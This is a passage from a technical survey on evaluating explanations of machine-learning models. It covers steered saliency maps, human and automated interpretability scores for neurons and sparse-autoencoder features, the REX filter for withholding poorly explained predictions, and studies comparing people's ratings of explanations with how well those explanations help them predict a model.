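The third use changes the explanation itself. RISE, an explainer from Petsiuk and colleagues, covers an image with many random masks and records the classifier's probability for the predicted class each time. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high, so the parts of the image that supported the prediction stand out.

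Kazmierczak and colleagues replace the probability with a weighted sum:

weight of a mask = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × probability

With λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE. With λ = 1, only the PASTA score counts.

In an invented example, the snow classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when a mask leaves only the snow visible and 0.2 when it leaves only the animal. The PASTA scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.3 for the snow mask and 0.8 for the animal mask. Ordinary RISE gives the snow mask more weight, 0.9 to 0.2. With λ = 0.7, the weights become 0.48 for the snow and 0.62 for the animal, so the map favours the animal. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.58, above which the map looks better but describes the classifier less accurately.

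PASTA scores run from 1 to 5 and probabilities from 0 to 1, and the paper does not mention rescaling either. Without rescaling, the PASTA score could have far more than 70% of the influence at λ = 0.7.

The paper gives figures for two images, using faithfulness correlation again.

| Image | λ | PASTA score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Home or hotel" | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
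| | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
| "Renaissance" | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For "home or hotel", moving all the weight to the PASTA score raised that score by 0.19 and cut faithfulness by two thirds. For "Renaissance", the same shift raised the PASTA score by 0.33 and hardly changed faithfulness.

At λ = 1, the classifier's probabilities play no part in the map, so any classifier that labelled the building "Renaissance" would get the same map from the same masks, whatever it relied on. The steered "Renaissance" map nevertheless scores 0.067, almost the same as ordinary RISE. This suggests either that ordinary RISE revealed little about this classifier or that the metric could not distinguish the two maps. The similar scores don't show that steering was harmless or that the steered map kept information about the classifier.

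Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that setting λ = 1 ignores the model's true behaviour, and report that at that setting the map for "home or hotel" marked some regions wrongly and omitted others. They also noticed that large heatmaps tend to receive high PASTA scores. This fits the annotators' slight preference for less sparse maps, but an explainer that maximizes the score could turn that preference into a strong bias.

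No annotators rated the steered maps, so it is also unclear whether people would prefer them. The gains of 0.06 to 0.33 points are small compared with the PASTA score's typical error of about 1 point on the match question. Some of that error would cancel when comparing two maps of the same image, but steering also favors maps that the scoring network mistakenly rates too highly.

The paper's conclusion nevertheless repeats the claim that explanations can become more pleasing to people without losing faithfulness. The best evidence is the intermediate setting, λ = 0.7, where faithfulness fell by about 11% on one image and rose by about 6% on the other. Two images are too few to establish a general rule, and the PASTA score improved only slightly on both. A convincing test would cover hundreds of images, include classifiers with planted shortcuts, and have new annotators compare the steered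 maps with the originals. It would also report the faithfulness of maps that ignore the classifier, such as those at λ = 1, because a steered map should be clearly more faithful than a plausible guess.

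## Scoring how interpretable neurons and features are

PASTA's annotators could not check an explanation against the classifier, but researchers can check an explanation of a single unit inside a network. A unit is a neuron, or a group of neurons that apply the same filter to every part of an image. It responds to any input with a number, called its activation, which a program can record. To test a claim that a unit responds to dogs, researchers can compare its activations for dogs with those for everything else.

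Scoring neurons and features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks operate internally. People can help judge whether a neuron or feature has a meaning they can grasp, since many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. They can also help judge whether a particular written description of it is right. Both judgments are needed because a neuron or feature with a clear meaning may still have a bad description.

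### Predicting which image activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, scored how interpretable units are by testing people instead of asking for their opinion. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new images, one of each kind, appeared in the middle, and participants had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Someone who sees nine dogs on the strong side, and a dog and a teapot in the middle, will pick the dog. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

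About 30 crowdworkers judged each unit. Each worker did 40 real trials, with five obvious ones mixed in as attention checks. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image models, but only 76,000 passed the quality checks. Most of the rejected responses failed for reasons such as wrong answers on the obvious trials or suspiciously quick answers, though some were rejected because the person had taken part twice.

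The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. People scored about 80% on all of them. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. There was no sign that scale helps within this range, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

The 80% accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of the whole image collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from around the 99th percentile of activation. Such images still activate a unit more than almost all others, but accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic reference images, which an algorithm had optimized to activate the unit, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest at first did not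 reliably stay easy. People had learned to recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly, but this gave them little understanding of how it responds to other images.

### A machine score for the same task

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a calculation. It uses DreamSim, a model other researchers had trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images look.

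For each of the two new images, a program takes the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It then subtracts the result for the wrong image from the result for the right one. If this difference is D, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/0.16))

Suppose the right image has average similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, and the wrong image has 0.35 and 0.40. D is 0.30 − (−0.05), or 0.35, and p is 0.90. The average of p over 20 such pairs is the Machine Interpretability Score. (The published formula multiplies D by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. With similarities between −1 and 1, that would cap the score at about 0.65, and the reported scores reach 0.99, so division is probably what the researchers did.)

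Only the constant 0.16 was fitted to the human answers, using 5% of the units. It stretches or compresses the scores but hardly changes their order. This score gets its human judgment almost entirely from DreamSim, whereas PASTA's scoring network had many fitted parameters and could have picked up quirks of its annotators.

Across individual units, the machine score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise from having only 30 answers per unit would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between averages for whole models, but this is weaker evidence. It covers 14 conditions, which seem to include the harder versions of the task, and harder versions lower both human accuracy and the machine score.

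In a more convincing test, the researchers made their predictions before collecting human data. In GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the experiment with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between machine scores and human performance was 0.85, though selecting units with extreme scores makes a high correlation more likely.

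The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared within models during training. These results assume that DreamSim continues to match human judgments, which no one has checked for most of the 835 models. The score would probably be too low for a unit that responds to anything found at a birthday party, because candles, balloons and wrapping paper look nothing alike, even though a person might easily see what they have in common.

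### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In language models, the usual explanation of a unit is a sentence instead of a set of images. Many researchers also prefer to explain features instead of neurons. They extract these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature has a single meaning, unlike a neuron, which often has several.

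*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second LLM, the simulator, receives only the description and predicts the activation for every word of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.

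EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this work, illustrates the weakness of simulation with a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description can be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). In a 100-word text that contains "stop" three times, after "don't", "won't" and "bus", the feature is active on the first two. A simulator with the broad description marks all three and gets a correlation of 0.81, while one with the narrow description marks only the first and gets 0.70. Simulation favours broad descriptions because most texts contain few of the cases where those descriptions are wrong.

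*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, introduced two simpler tests. In one, called detection, an LLM reads the description and decides which whole passages activate the feature.

| Passage | Feature active? | Broad description predicts | Narrow description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't stop" | yes | yes | yes |
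| "It won't stop raining" | yes | yes | no |
| "The bus stop is closed" | no | yes | no |
| "She walked home" | no | no | no |

Each description gives the right answer for three of the four passages. The broad description would have a perfect score without the bus stop passage, so detection scores depend heavily on which inactive passages the researchers include.

Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right words. The LLM is given a passage with some words marked and judges whether they fit the description. In the toy example, it should accept "It won't **stop** raining" and reject "It won't stop **raining**". A vague description such as "refusing to give up" might do well on detection but help little in choosing between these two markings.

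Both tests need only one answer per passage, while simulation needs a number for every word. This difference and the use of cheaper open models as judges cut the cost about 150-fold, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

### Do people agree with these scores?

OpenAI paid contractors to write their own descriptions and to judge GPT-4's. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the paper, reports that people preferred the descriptions with higher simulation scores, but that the simulator had not reached human performance at predicting activations. OpenAI says that GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those that people wrote.

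The evidence from the 2024 study is harder to interpret because its human evaluators did a somewhat different task from the LLM. Paulo and Belrose (2025), both EleutherAI researchers, removed that problem in a follow-up, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They also wanted to do without descriptions, because a low detection score can mean that the feature is muddled or just that an LLM described it badly, whereas their test measures only the feature.

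Each trial shows five short passages with certain words highlighted. Four activate the feature, and the judge has to find the fifth, the intruder. People found it 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better when the feature was strongly active. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did the same task, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

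This is close agreement, given that people saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature. But those people were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew more about such features than most raters would. The intruders were also easy to spot in one respect, because they came from passages that activate other features. An intruder about a bus stop, for example, would seldom have appeared among the passages for "don't stop". A high score means that a feature's passages have something recognizable in common, which may be only part of what activates the feature.

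Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that needs less compute, based on whether a small embedding model places a feature's passages close together. It resembles the DreamSim calculation, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.48. They suspect that the embedding mostly reflects the passage as a whole and depends little on which word is highlighted. Similarity seems to be a better substitute for human judgment when the thing to recognize fills an image than when it is one word in a sentence.

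For scores that do use descriptions, *C²R* (2026) had three people repeat the judge's task on 30 features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. With 15 predictions per feature, that match rate means about one mismatch for every two or three features. For so few mismatches to lower the correlation to 0.74, the features' scores must have been very similar. The judge is probably good enough to show that a feature is broadly interpretable, but less good at ranking features with nearly equal scores.

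The scoring setup can affect scores more than the judge does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in these scores, and that misleading descriptions can score well. The prompts alone could cause such problems. The paper's detection prompt asks which passages have the feature, then tells the LLM to answer 1 if a sentence is "correctly labeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same pipeline.

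### Opinions and tasks

Some studies still ask people what they think of a description. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of descriptions of what 40 features do, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. When the researchers counted a rating of 4 or higher as a pass, their automated score agreed with one annotator on 38 of the 40 features and with the other on 37. The researchers deliberately sampled a mix of low, middle and high scores, so agreement might be lower on a more typical set. They claim only that their score matches judgments of plausibility, which is fair because people can agree that a wrong description sounds right.

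Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that most earlier studies of image models showed raters the images that activate a unit most and asked how well a description fits them. That measures only recall, the share of activating images that the description covers. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animal" fits every image shown and should get a good rating, although the unit ignores cats. More careful raters would not help, because they don't see the images that would prove the description wrong.

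Raters can label images instead of giving their opinion of a unit's description. They see a concept, such as "lizard", with 15 images, and select the images that contain it. A program then calculates the correlation between those labels and the unit's activations to measure how well "lizard" describes the unit. Raters only have to recognize lizards, which people are good at.

Even on this simple task, crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, one rater labeling all of them would correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for this. If the prior probability of a lizard is 1%, two raters who both say yes raise it only to 31%. If the vision-language model SigLIP had already put the probability at 50%, the same two answers would raise it to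 98%. SigLIP also helps select which images to show raters. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720.

The study compared five explainers on 200 units. Linear Explanations, which was designed to describe the whole range of a unit's activations, scored highest, but its average correlations were only 0.21 for one model and 0.24 for the other. Two explainers based on LLMs did no better than older methods. Rater errors partly explain the low correlations, and one-concept descriptions of units with several meanings probably explain more. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to write its descriptions, so SigLIP's guesses may have biased the scores in its favour. When the researchers set the prior to 1% for every image, it still scored highest on both models, but its leads shrank to 0.02 and 0.03, not much more than the standard errors.

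A task can test descriptions of text features just as directly. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a description of a feature and two texts with similar meanings, then chose which text activated the feature. They averaged 31.67 correct answers out of 50 with descriptions from an existing method, Activation Oracles, and more with SAEExplainer's descriptions. Guessing would average 25. Because the two texts are similar, this test penalizes broad descriptions that would pass a simulation test.

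Tasks also have drawbacks. A right-or-wrong answer carries little information, and with 30 answers per unit, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Results also depend on how difficult researchers make the task, as the drop at the 99th percentile showed. But for the question of what activates a unit, task answers seem a better basis for a metric than ratings. The correct answer does not depend on taste, and the machine score came close to the limit set by noise in the human answers. PASTA's predictions of opinions followed the ratings much less closely, though the two studies differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison.

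Neither signal measures how a unit affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. It first checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its description and on no others, then intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the described concept through the model. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4's scoring assigned the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the second found little evidence of a causal role.

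## REX, a filter that uses human and automated scores together

A learned score can also determine whether a user sees an explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, first posted in July 2025 and later revised, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues argue that a model should withhold any prediction it cannot explain well and leave the decision to a person or a more complex model.

Some existing models can withhold predictions, an approach called learning to reject. They usually do so when their confidence is low or when the input is unlike their training data. Neither rule would stop the snow classifier from labelling a wolf in snow, because the answer is right, the confidence may be high and the training photographs look similar. Stradiotti and colleagues therefore propose learning to reject low-quality explanations. Their filter is called REX, and the first version of the paper presented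 a simpler form called ULER.

### The rule and the quality score

The filter follows one rule:

- if φ < τ, withhold both the prediction and the explanation
- otherwise, show both

Here φ is a quality score for the explanation and τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.4, the user sees a prediction whose explanation scores 0.6 but not one whose explanation scores 0.3.

The score comes from a classifier separate from the model that makes the predictions. For each explanation, this classifier receives the feature weights, a measurement of their faithfulness and a measurement of their stability.

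Most of the tests use weights from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that replaces combinations of features with values from the training data and records how the prediction changes. KernelSHAP usually tries only a random sample of combinations, so two runs on the same prediction can give different weights. Stability is the average correlation between the weights from ten runs.

Faithfulness combines two quantities. Sufficiency is high if the prediction stays the same when a program alters the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and necessity is high if the prediction changes when the program alters the relevant ones:

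sufficiency = e^(−average change from altering irrelevant features)

necessity = 1 − e^(−average change from altering relevant features)

Suppose changing the irrelevant features moves the predicted probability by 0.05 and changing the relevant ones moves it by 0.40. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and necessity is 0.33. Faithfulness is 0.49, the harmonic mean of the two, which is an average that stays close to the lower value.

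The classifier learns from explanations labeled 1 for high quality or 0 for low quality. The labels can follow any definition of quality, but Stradiotti and colleagues expect most of them to reflect both what an automated metric can detect and what only a person can judge.

It makes sense for a filter to use both human and automated scores because they catch different problems. A person would reject a map that correctly shows the model relying on the snow, and withholding that prediction is sensible because the model's reasoning is poor. Only an automated metric could catch a map that highlights the animal when the model didn't rely on it.

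### Flags on single features

Labels are expensive, so REX can also use cheaper feedback. After judging an explanation, raters can flag individual features whose weights look wrong. A program then makes several slightly altered copies of the explanation and adds them to the training data with the original label.

The program alters different weights depending on the label. Suppose a rater sees this explanation of a refused loan and flags the postcode.

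| | Income | Missed payments | Postcode (flagged) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, if the rater judged it good | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.40 | good |
| Altered copy | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.46 | good |
| Original, if the rater judged it poor | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.40 | poor |
| Altered copy | −0.54 | −0.27 | −0.40 | poor |

If the rater accepted the explanation despite the postcode, a small change to the postcode's weight should not change that verdict. If the rater rejected it, the postcode is presumably the reason, so the program keeps that weight and varies the other two. The classifier learns from the copies which weights matter to the verdict. The changes are random and larger for features whose weights vary more across the dataset.

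The assumption can fail, since a rater who tolerates a postcode weight of −0.40 might not tolerate −0.60. The copies also keep the original's faithfulness and stability values, although measuring the altered weights could give different ones. In simulated tests of ULER, the extra examples raised AUROC by only about 2%. That may still be worthwhile, because people who have just judged an explanation can flag features with little extra effort.

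### Simulated tests

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX without human raters on five datasets. In one, a synthetic breast cancer dataset, the model predicts whether a patient needs surgery. In another, the model uses brain recordings to predict whether someone is asleep or awake. The other three are the standard benchmarks Adult, COMPAS and CelebA.

A program labelled an explanation as good only if it was plausible and was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable. To check plausibility, it compared the weights with lists of features that should and should not matter for the task. For the two medical datasets, these lists came from clinical guidelines.

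The researchers trained each filter on 40% of the explanations, chose its settings on 10% and tested it on the other half. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. REX had an average AUROC of 0.90 on CelebA and 0.99 on COMPAS. The table compares REX with four other filters on the remaining datasets.

| What the filter scores | Breast cancer | Sleep | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, faithfulness and stability (REX) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
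| How familiar the input is | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| How confident the model is | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| How familiar the explanation is | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Weights only (adapted PASTA) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The score of 0.24 on the sleep data is far below chance, which means the model's most confident predictions tended to have the worst explanations. A filter that withheld the *most* confident predictions would have scored 0.76, almost the same as REX. The faithfulness metric may be partly responsible for this pattern. When a model is very confident, altering a few features may barely change its predicted probability, so necessity is low and the explanation counts as unfaithful.

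The labels also make part of REX's task easy. Two of the three conditions are cut-offs on faithfulness and stability, and the classifier receives both scores as inputs. For those two conditions, it only has to learn the cut-offs.

Suppose that out of 100 explanations, 10 fail only on faithfulness, 10 only on stability and 10 only on plausibility. A classifier that learned the faithfulness and stability cut-offs perfectly but nothing about plausibility would rank 20 of the 30 poor explanations below every good one and place the other 10 at random. Its AUROC would be (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/30, or 0.83. If 40 explanations failed only on plausibility instead of 10, its AUROC would be 0.67.

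An AUROC for the combined label therefore doesn't show how well REX learned to recognize implausible explanations. Measuring that would require a separate AUROC for the plausibility label. The comparison with the other filters is also uneven, since none of the four in the table receives the faithfulness and stability values that help define the labels. Stradiotti and colleagues report that REX also beats filters that use a single measure of explanation quality, but a label with three conditions favours a filter with information about all three.

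The tests of ULER avoided this problem. ULER receives only the feature weights, and its simulated expert was a second model, usually a random forest. A program labelled an explanation as poor if its weights had a correlation below 0.25 with the weights for the second model's prediction on the same case. ULER did not receive this second set of weights, so it could not simply learn a cut-off on one of its inputs. It still reached an AUROC of between 0.75 and 0.93 on eight datasets. This is better evidence that a filter can learn someone else's standard from labelled examples, although the labels came from a program that applied the same standard every time.

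### The football study

To test the filter on human judgments, the researchers built a model that estimates the probability that a football shot will become a goal. Television broadcasts show such estimates, and clubs use them when recruiting players. The researchers trained the model on 21,337 shots from the top English, Spanish, German and French leagues in the 2015–16 season, then explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from the top Italian league.

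The model uses five features: the shot's distance from the goal, the angle between the ball and the posts, the goalkeeper's distance from the goal line, the goalkeeper's sideways distance from the line between the centres of the two goals, and the distance to the nearest defender. A rater can judge all of these from a diagram of the players' positions.

The researchers used the crowdworking site Prolific to recruit 175 people who both watched and played football, all from European countries where the sport is popular. Each person judged 30 shots, and five people rated each explanation. Participants first saw the diagram with the predicted probability and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. Then they saw the explanation, with an arrow for each feature, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent it was with the explanation they would give themselves. Finally, they flagged any features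 that the model seemed to use incorrectly.

Asking about the prediction first was a sensible precaution, because people could express disagreement with the model there instead of in their answer to the second question. The second question closely resembles PASTA's match question, so it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, gave every explanation the same score or never flagged a feature. This left 149 people and about 4.3 ratings per explanation. An explanation counted as low quality if its average rating was below 3, so one that everybody rated neutral counted as high quality. People flagged an average of 1.8 features in low-quality explanations and 0.7 in high-quality ones, which suggests that the flags and the ratings reflect the same opinions.

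REX had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the adapted PASTA score and 0.46 for the model's confidence. REX therefore ranked a good explanation above a poor one in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 0.53 is not a fair measure of PASTA because PASTA was designed for images, and the researchers had to drop its vision-language model and train only its small scoring network on five feature weights. The confidence result is more informative. It suggests that a filter designed to catch uncertain predictions would miss explanations that people dislike.

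REX's lead is probably real but less certain than it looks. In the ULER version of the study, a filter that withheld predictions at random had an average AUROC of 0.55, although its true AUROC is 0.50, so a gap of 0.05 can arise by chance. Stradiotti and colleagues found ULER's lead over the adapted PASTA score, 0.63 to 0.51, statistically significant at the 1% level. However, if they compared results across repeated splits of the same explanations, as in the simulated tests, those results are not independent and the test would overstate the lead's significance.

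The two versions of the study also suggest that the automated metrics contributed little. ULER scored 0.63 with the feature weights alone, and REX scored 0.64 after the researchers added faithfulness and stability. The adapted PASTA score rose by 0.02 between versions with no new inputs, so REX's 0.01 gain over ULER may not be a real improvement. In the ULER study, faithfulness and stability each scored 0.55 when used alone, the same as the random filter.

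One reason is that the raters judged only plausibility. Another may be that neither metric varied much with the explanation. Five features have only 32 combinations, so KernelSHAP may have tried them all and produced the same weights on every run. In the ULER version, a feature counts as relevant if its weight is nonzero. If all five weights were nonzero, as they usually would be, the faithfulness score would measure how much the prediction changes when a program alters every feature, whatever the weights are.

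The football study therefore tests whether a classifier can learn plausibility from ratings, not whether human and automated scores work better together. Testing the combination would require labels that depend on both. For example, the researchers could plant a shortcut in the football model and have experts who know about it judge whether each explanation reveals it.

### Why real raters are harder to predict

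The drop from as much as 0.99 with simulated raters to 0.64 with real ones has at least two likely causes. The first is that noise in people's ratings can make labels wrong, which did not happen with the simulated labels. Suppose an explanation's average rating over a very large group would be 3.3, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of five ratings would have a standard error of 0.45, so about a quarter of the time it would fall below 3 and the training data would label a good explanation as poor.

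*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of tweets in 13 languages, proposes that agreement between annotators roughly limits how well a classifier can match them. That supports the first cause, though the limit is looser here because the average of five ratings is more reliable than one person's rating. The study also found several datasets where low-quality annotation alone could not explain the classifier's poor performance, so low agreement is not enough to explain a low score.

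The second cause is missing information. A rater sees where everyone is standing, but REX receives only the five weights and two metrics. A small positive weight for "distance to goal" might be sensible for a shot from the edge of the penalty area but absurd for one from the halfway line. The weights only partly indicate the shot's position, through the model's usual tendency to give close shots a more positive weight.

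In the simulated tests of ULER, giving the filter the original case as well as the explanation lowered its AUROC by about 16% on average. Stradiotti and colleagues think the filter had too few labels to learn how the two are related. With several thousand rated shots, the extra information might help.

### The disputed explanations

The figure of 0.64 also excludes the explanations that people disagreed on most. The researchers removed every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25, which left 718 of the 1,050. For example, ratings of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 would pass this filter, but 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 would not.

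They did this to make the labels more reliable, which is reasonable for training data, but they also removed the disputed explanations from the test data. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that the offensive-language classifiers it tested performed much worse on examples where annotators disagreed. It warns that a test without such examples can make a system look better than it is.

A filter in use cannot skip explanations that raters would disagree about, because nobody has rated them yet. If REX's scores contained no information about the 332 removed explanations, and the same share of them were poor as among the other 718, its AUROC across all 1,050 would be about 0.60, by a rough estimate. A low score on the disputed explanations would be partly due to their labels, which depend heavily on which five people rated them. Still, it would have been easy to train on the 718 and report results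 for all 1,050 as well.

Removing disputed explanations doesn't remove all the noise either. If five people rated an explanation at random, their ratings would pass the filter between 35% and 50% of the time, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the researchers used. The filter also removes explanations that divide raters for a good reason, such as one that makes sense to former goalkeepers but not to strikers.

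### What the filter costs

When REX withholds a prediction, someone else has to make the decision. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to withhold either as many predictions as people have time to handle or a share equal to that of poor explanations in the training data. A higher threshold stops more poor explanations but also withholds more good ones.

To see how much AUROC affects this drawback, suppose that 20 of 100 explanations are poor and the filter withholds 25 predictions, the highest rate in the paper's tests. Suppose also that the scores of good and poor explanations follow bell curves of equal width.

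| AUROC | Poor explanations withheld | Good explanations withheld | Poor explanations among the 75 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.64 (REX, football study) | 8 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.94 (REX, Adult) | 17 | 8 | 3 |

At 0.64, the filter withholds about two good explanations for every poor one. It hands a quarter of all decisions to people, but poor explanations fall only from 20% to 16% of those that users see. At 0.94, they fall to 4%, which could easily justify the extra work in a hospital or a court.

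Withholding a prediction because of its explanation does not necessarily prevent a wrong decision, since a correct prediction can have a poor explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues therefore recommend combining their filter with existing ones that catch doubtful predictions. This would withhold more predictions. If two filters each withheld 10% independently, together they would withhold 19%.

Hiding implausible explanations can also make a bad model look better. If a filter had removed the snow explanations from the wolf experiment and shown only those that highlighted an animal, the students might have kept trusting the classifier. Developers who use such a filter should examine the explanations it withholds, because they may be the best evidence of what is wrong with the model.

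## Whether highly rated explanations help people predict a model

The football raters judged whether each explanation matched their own, not whether it taught them anything about the model. But much of the appeal of human ratings is the hope that they pick out explanations that help people. The argument for that hope has three steps:

1. People can tell when an explanation helps them.
2. Their ratings report it.
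3. So a metric fitted to their ratings measures helpfulness.

Researchers test helpfulness by measuring performance, meaning how well people predict the model's outputs or make their own decisions with its advice.

### Equal satisfaction, unequal performance

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues compared three explainers on ratings, performance and automated metrics. GradCAM colours broad regions of a photograph, LIME picks out whole segments, and Guided Backpropagation mostly marks edges. The researchers recruited graduates in information and communication technology and randomly assigned each to one explainer. The paper reports 168 participants in the text and 166 in the results tables.

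For each of 12 object classes, participants saw three photographs with saliency maps and estimated how often the classifier, ResNet50, labels that class correctly. They also predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their trust in the maps and their satisfaction, using Hoffman and colleagues' scale.

| Measure | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
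|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automated metrics on which it did best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People rated no explainer above the others, but they performed best with GradCAM, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on the automated metrics. People estimated the model's accuracy significantly better with GradCAM than with either LIME or Guided Backpropagation, but on single photographs GradCAM's advantage was significant only over LIME.

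The differences in performance are small, and presentation may explain some of them. The GradCAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. The study also had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the explainers helped. ResNet50 correctly labels about three quarters of the photographs in its standard test set, so if the study's photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and called every label correct would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

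The ratings may also have been similar because each person saw only one explainer and had nothing to compare it with. Kares and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people favoured GradCAM over LIME, and a third in which GradCAM helped people more in a game. Direct comparisons might therefore agree with performance better than separate ratings do, although these results come from different studies.

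The researchers also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better automated scores. Better deletion scores and greater overlap with the object each predicted better estimates for two explainers, but better scores on several other metrics predicted worse estimates. This evidence is weak because there were only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes.

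One of the surprising results may come from interpreting a metric's scale in reverse. The paper treats a low "sparseness" value as a sign of a concise map, but Quantus, the software it used, normally gives higher values to more concentrated maps. If the paper did reverse the scale, Guided Backpropagation did best on five metrics, and sparser maps were associated with better estimates for two of the three explainers.

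An earlier experiment, reported in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), found more overlap between ratings and performance. In it, 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, so the change in their accuracy measured how much the explanations helped. Because the models were wrong on half of the test cases, students could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

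The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Besides LIME, the explanation methods were Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction usually stays the same; a decision-boundary method, which edits the input step by step until the prediction changes; and a prototype method, which shows a similar known case. A fifth condition combined all four.

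| Explainer | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 points | 4.78 | +1.0 points |
| Combination | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

On the income data, LIME had the highest rating and was the only explainer with a significant gain, but the combination had the second-highest rating and hardly any gain. The rank correlation between ratings and gains is 0.30 for income and 0.40 for reviews. With only five explainers, and gains uncertain by about 10 points either way, the true correlations could be very different.

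### Whether people notice when an explanation helps

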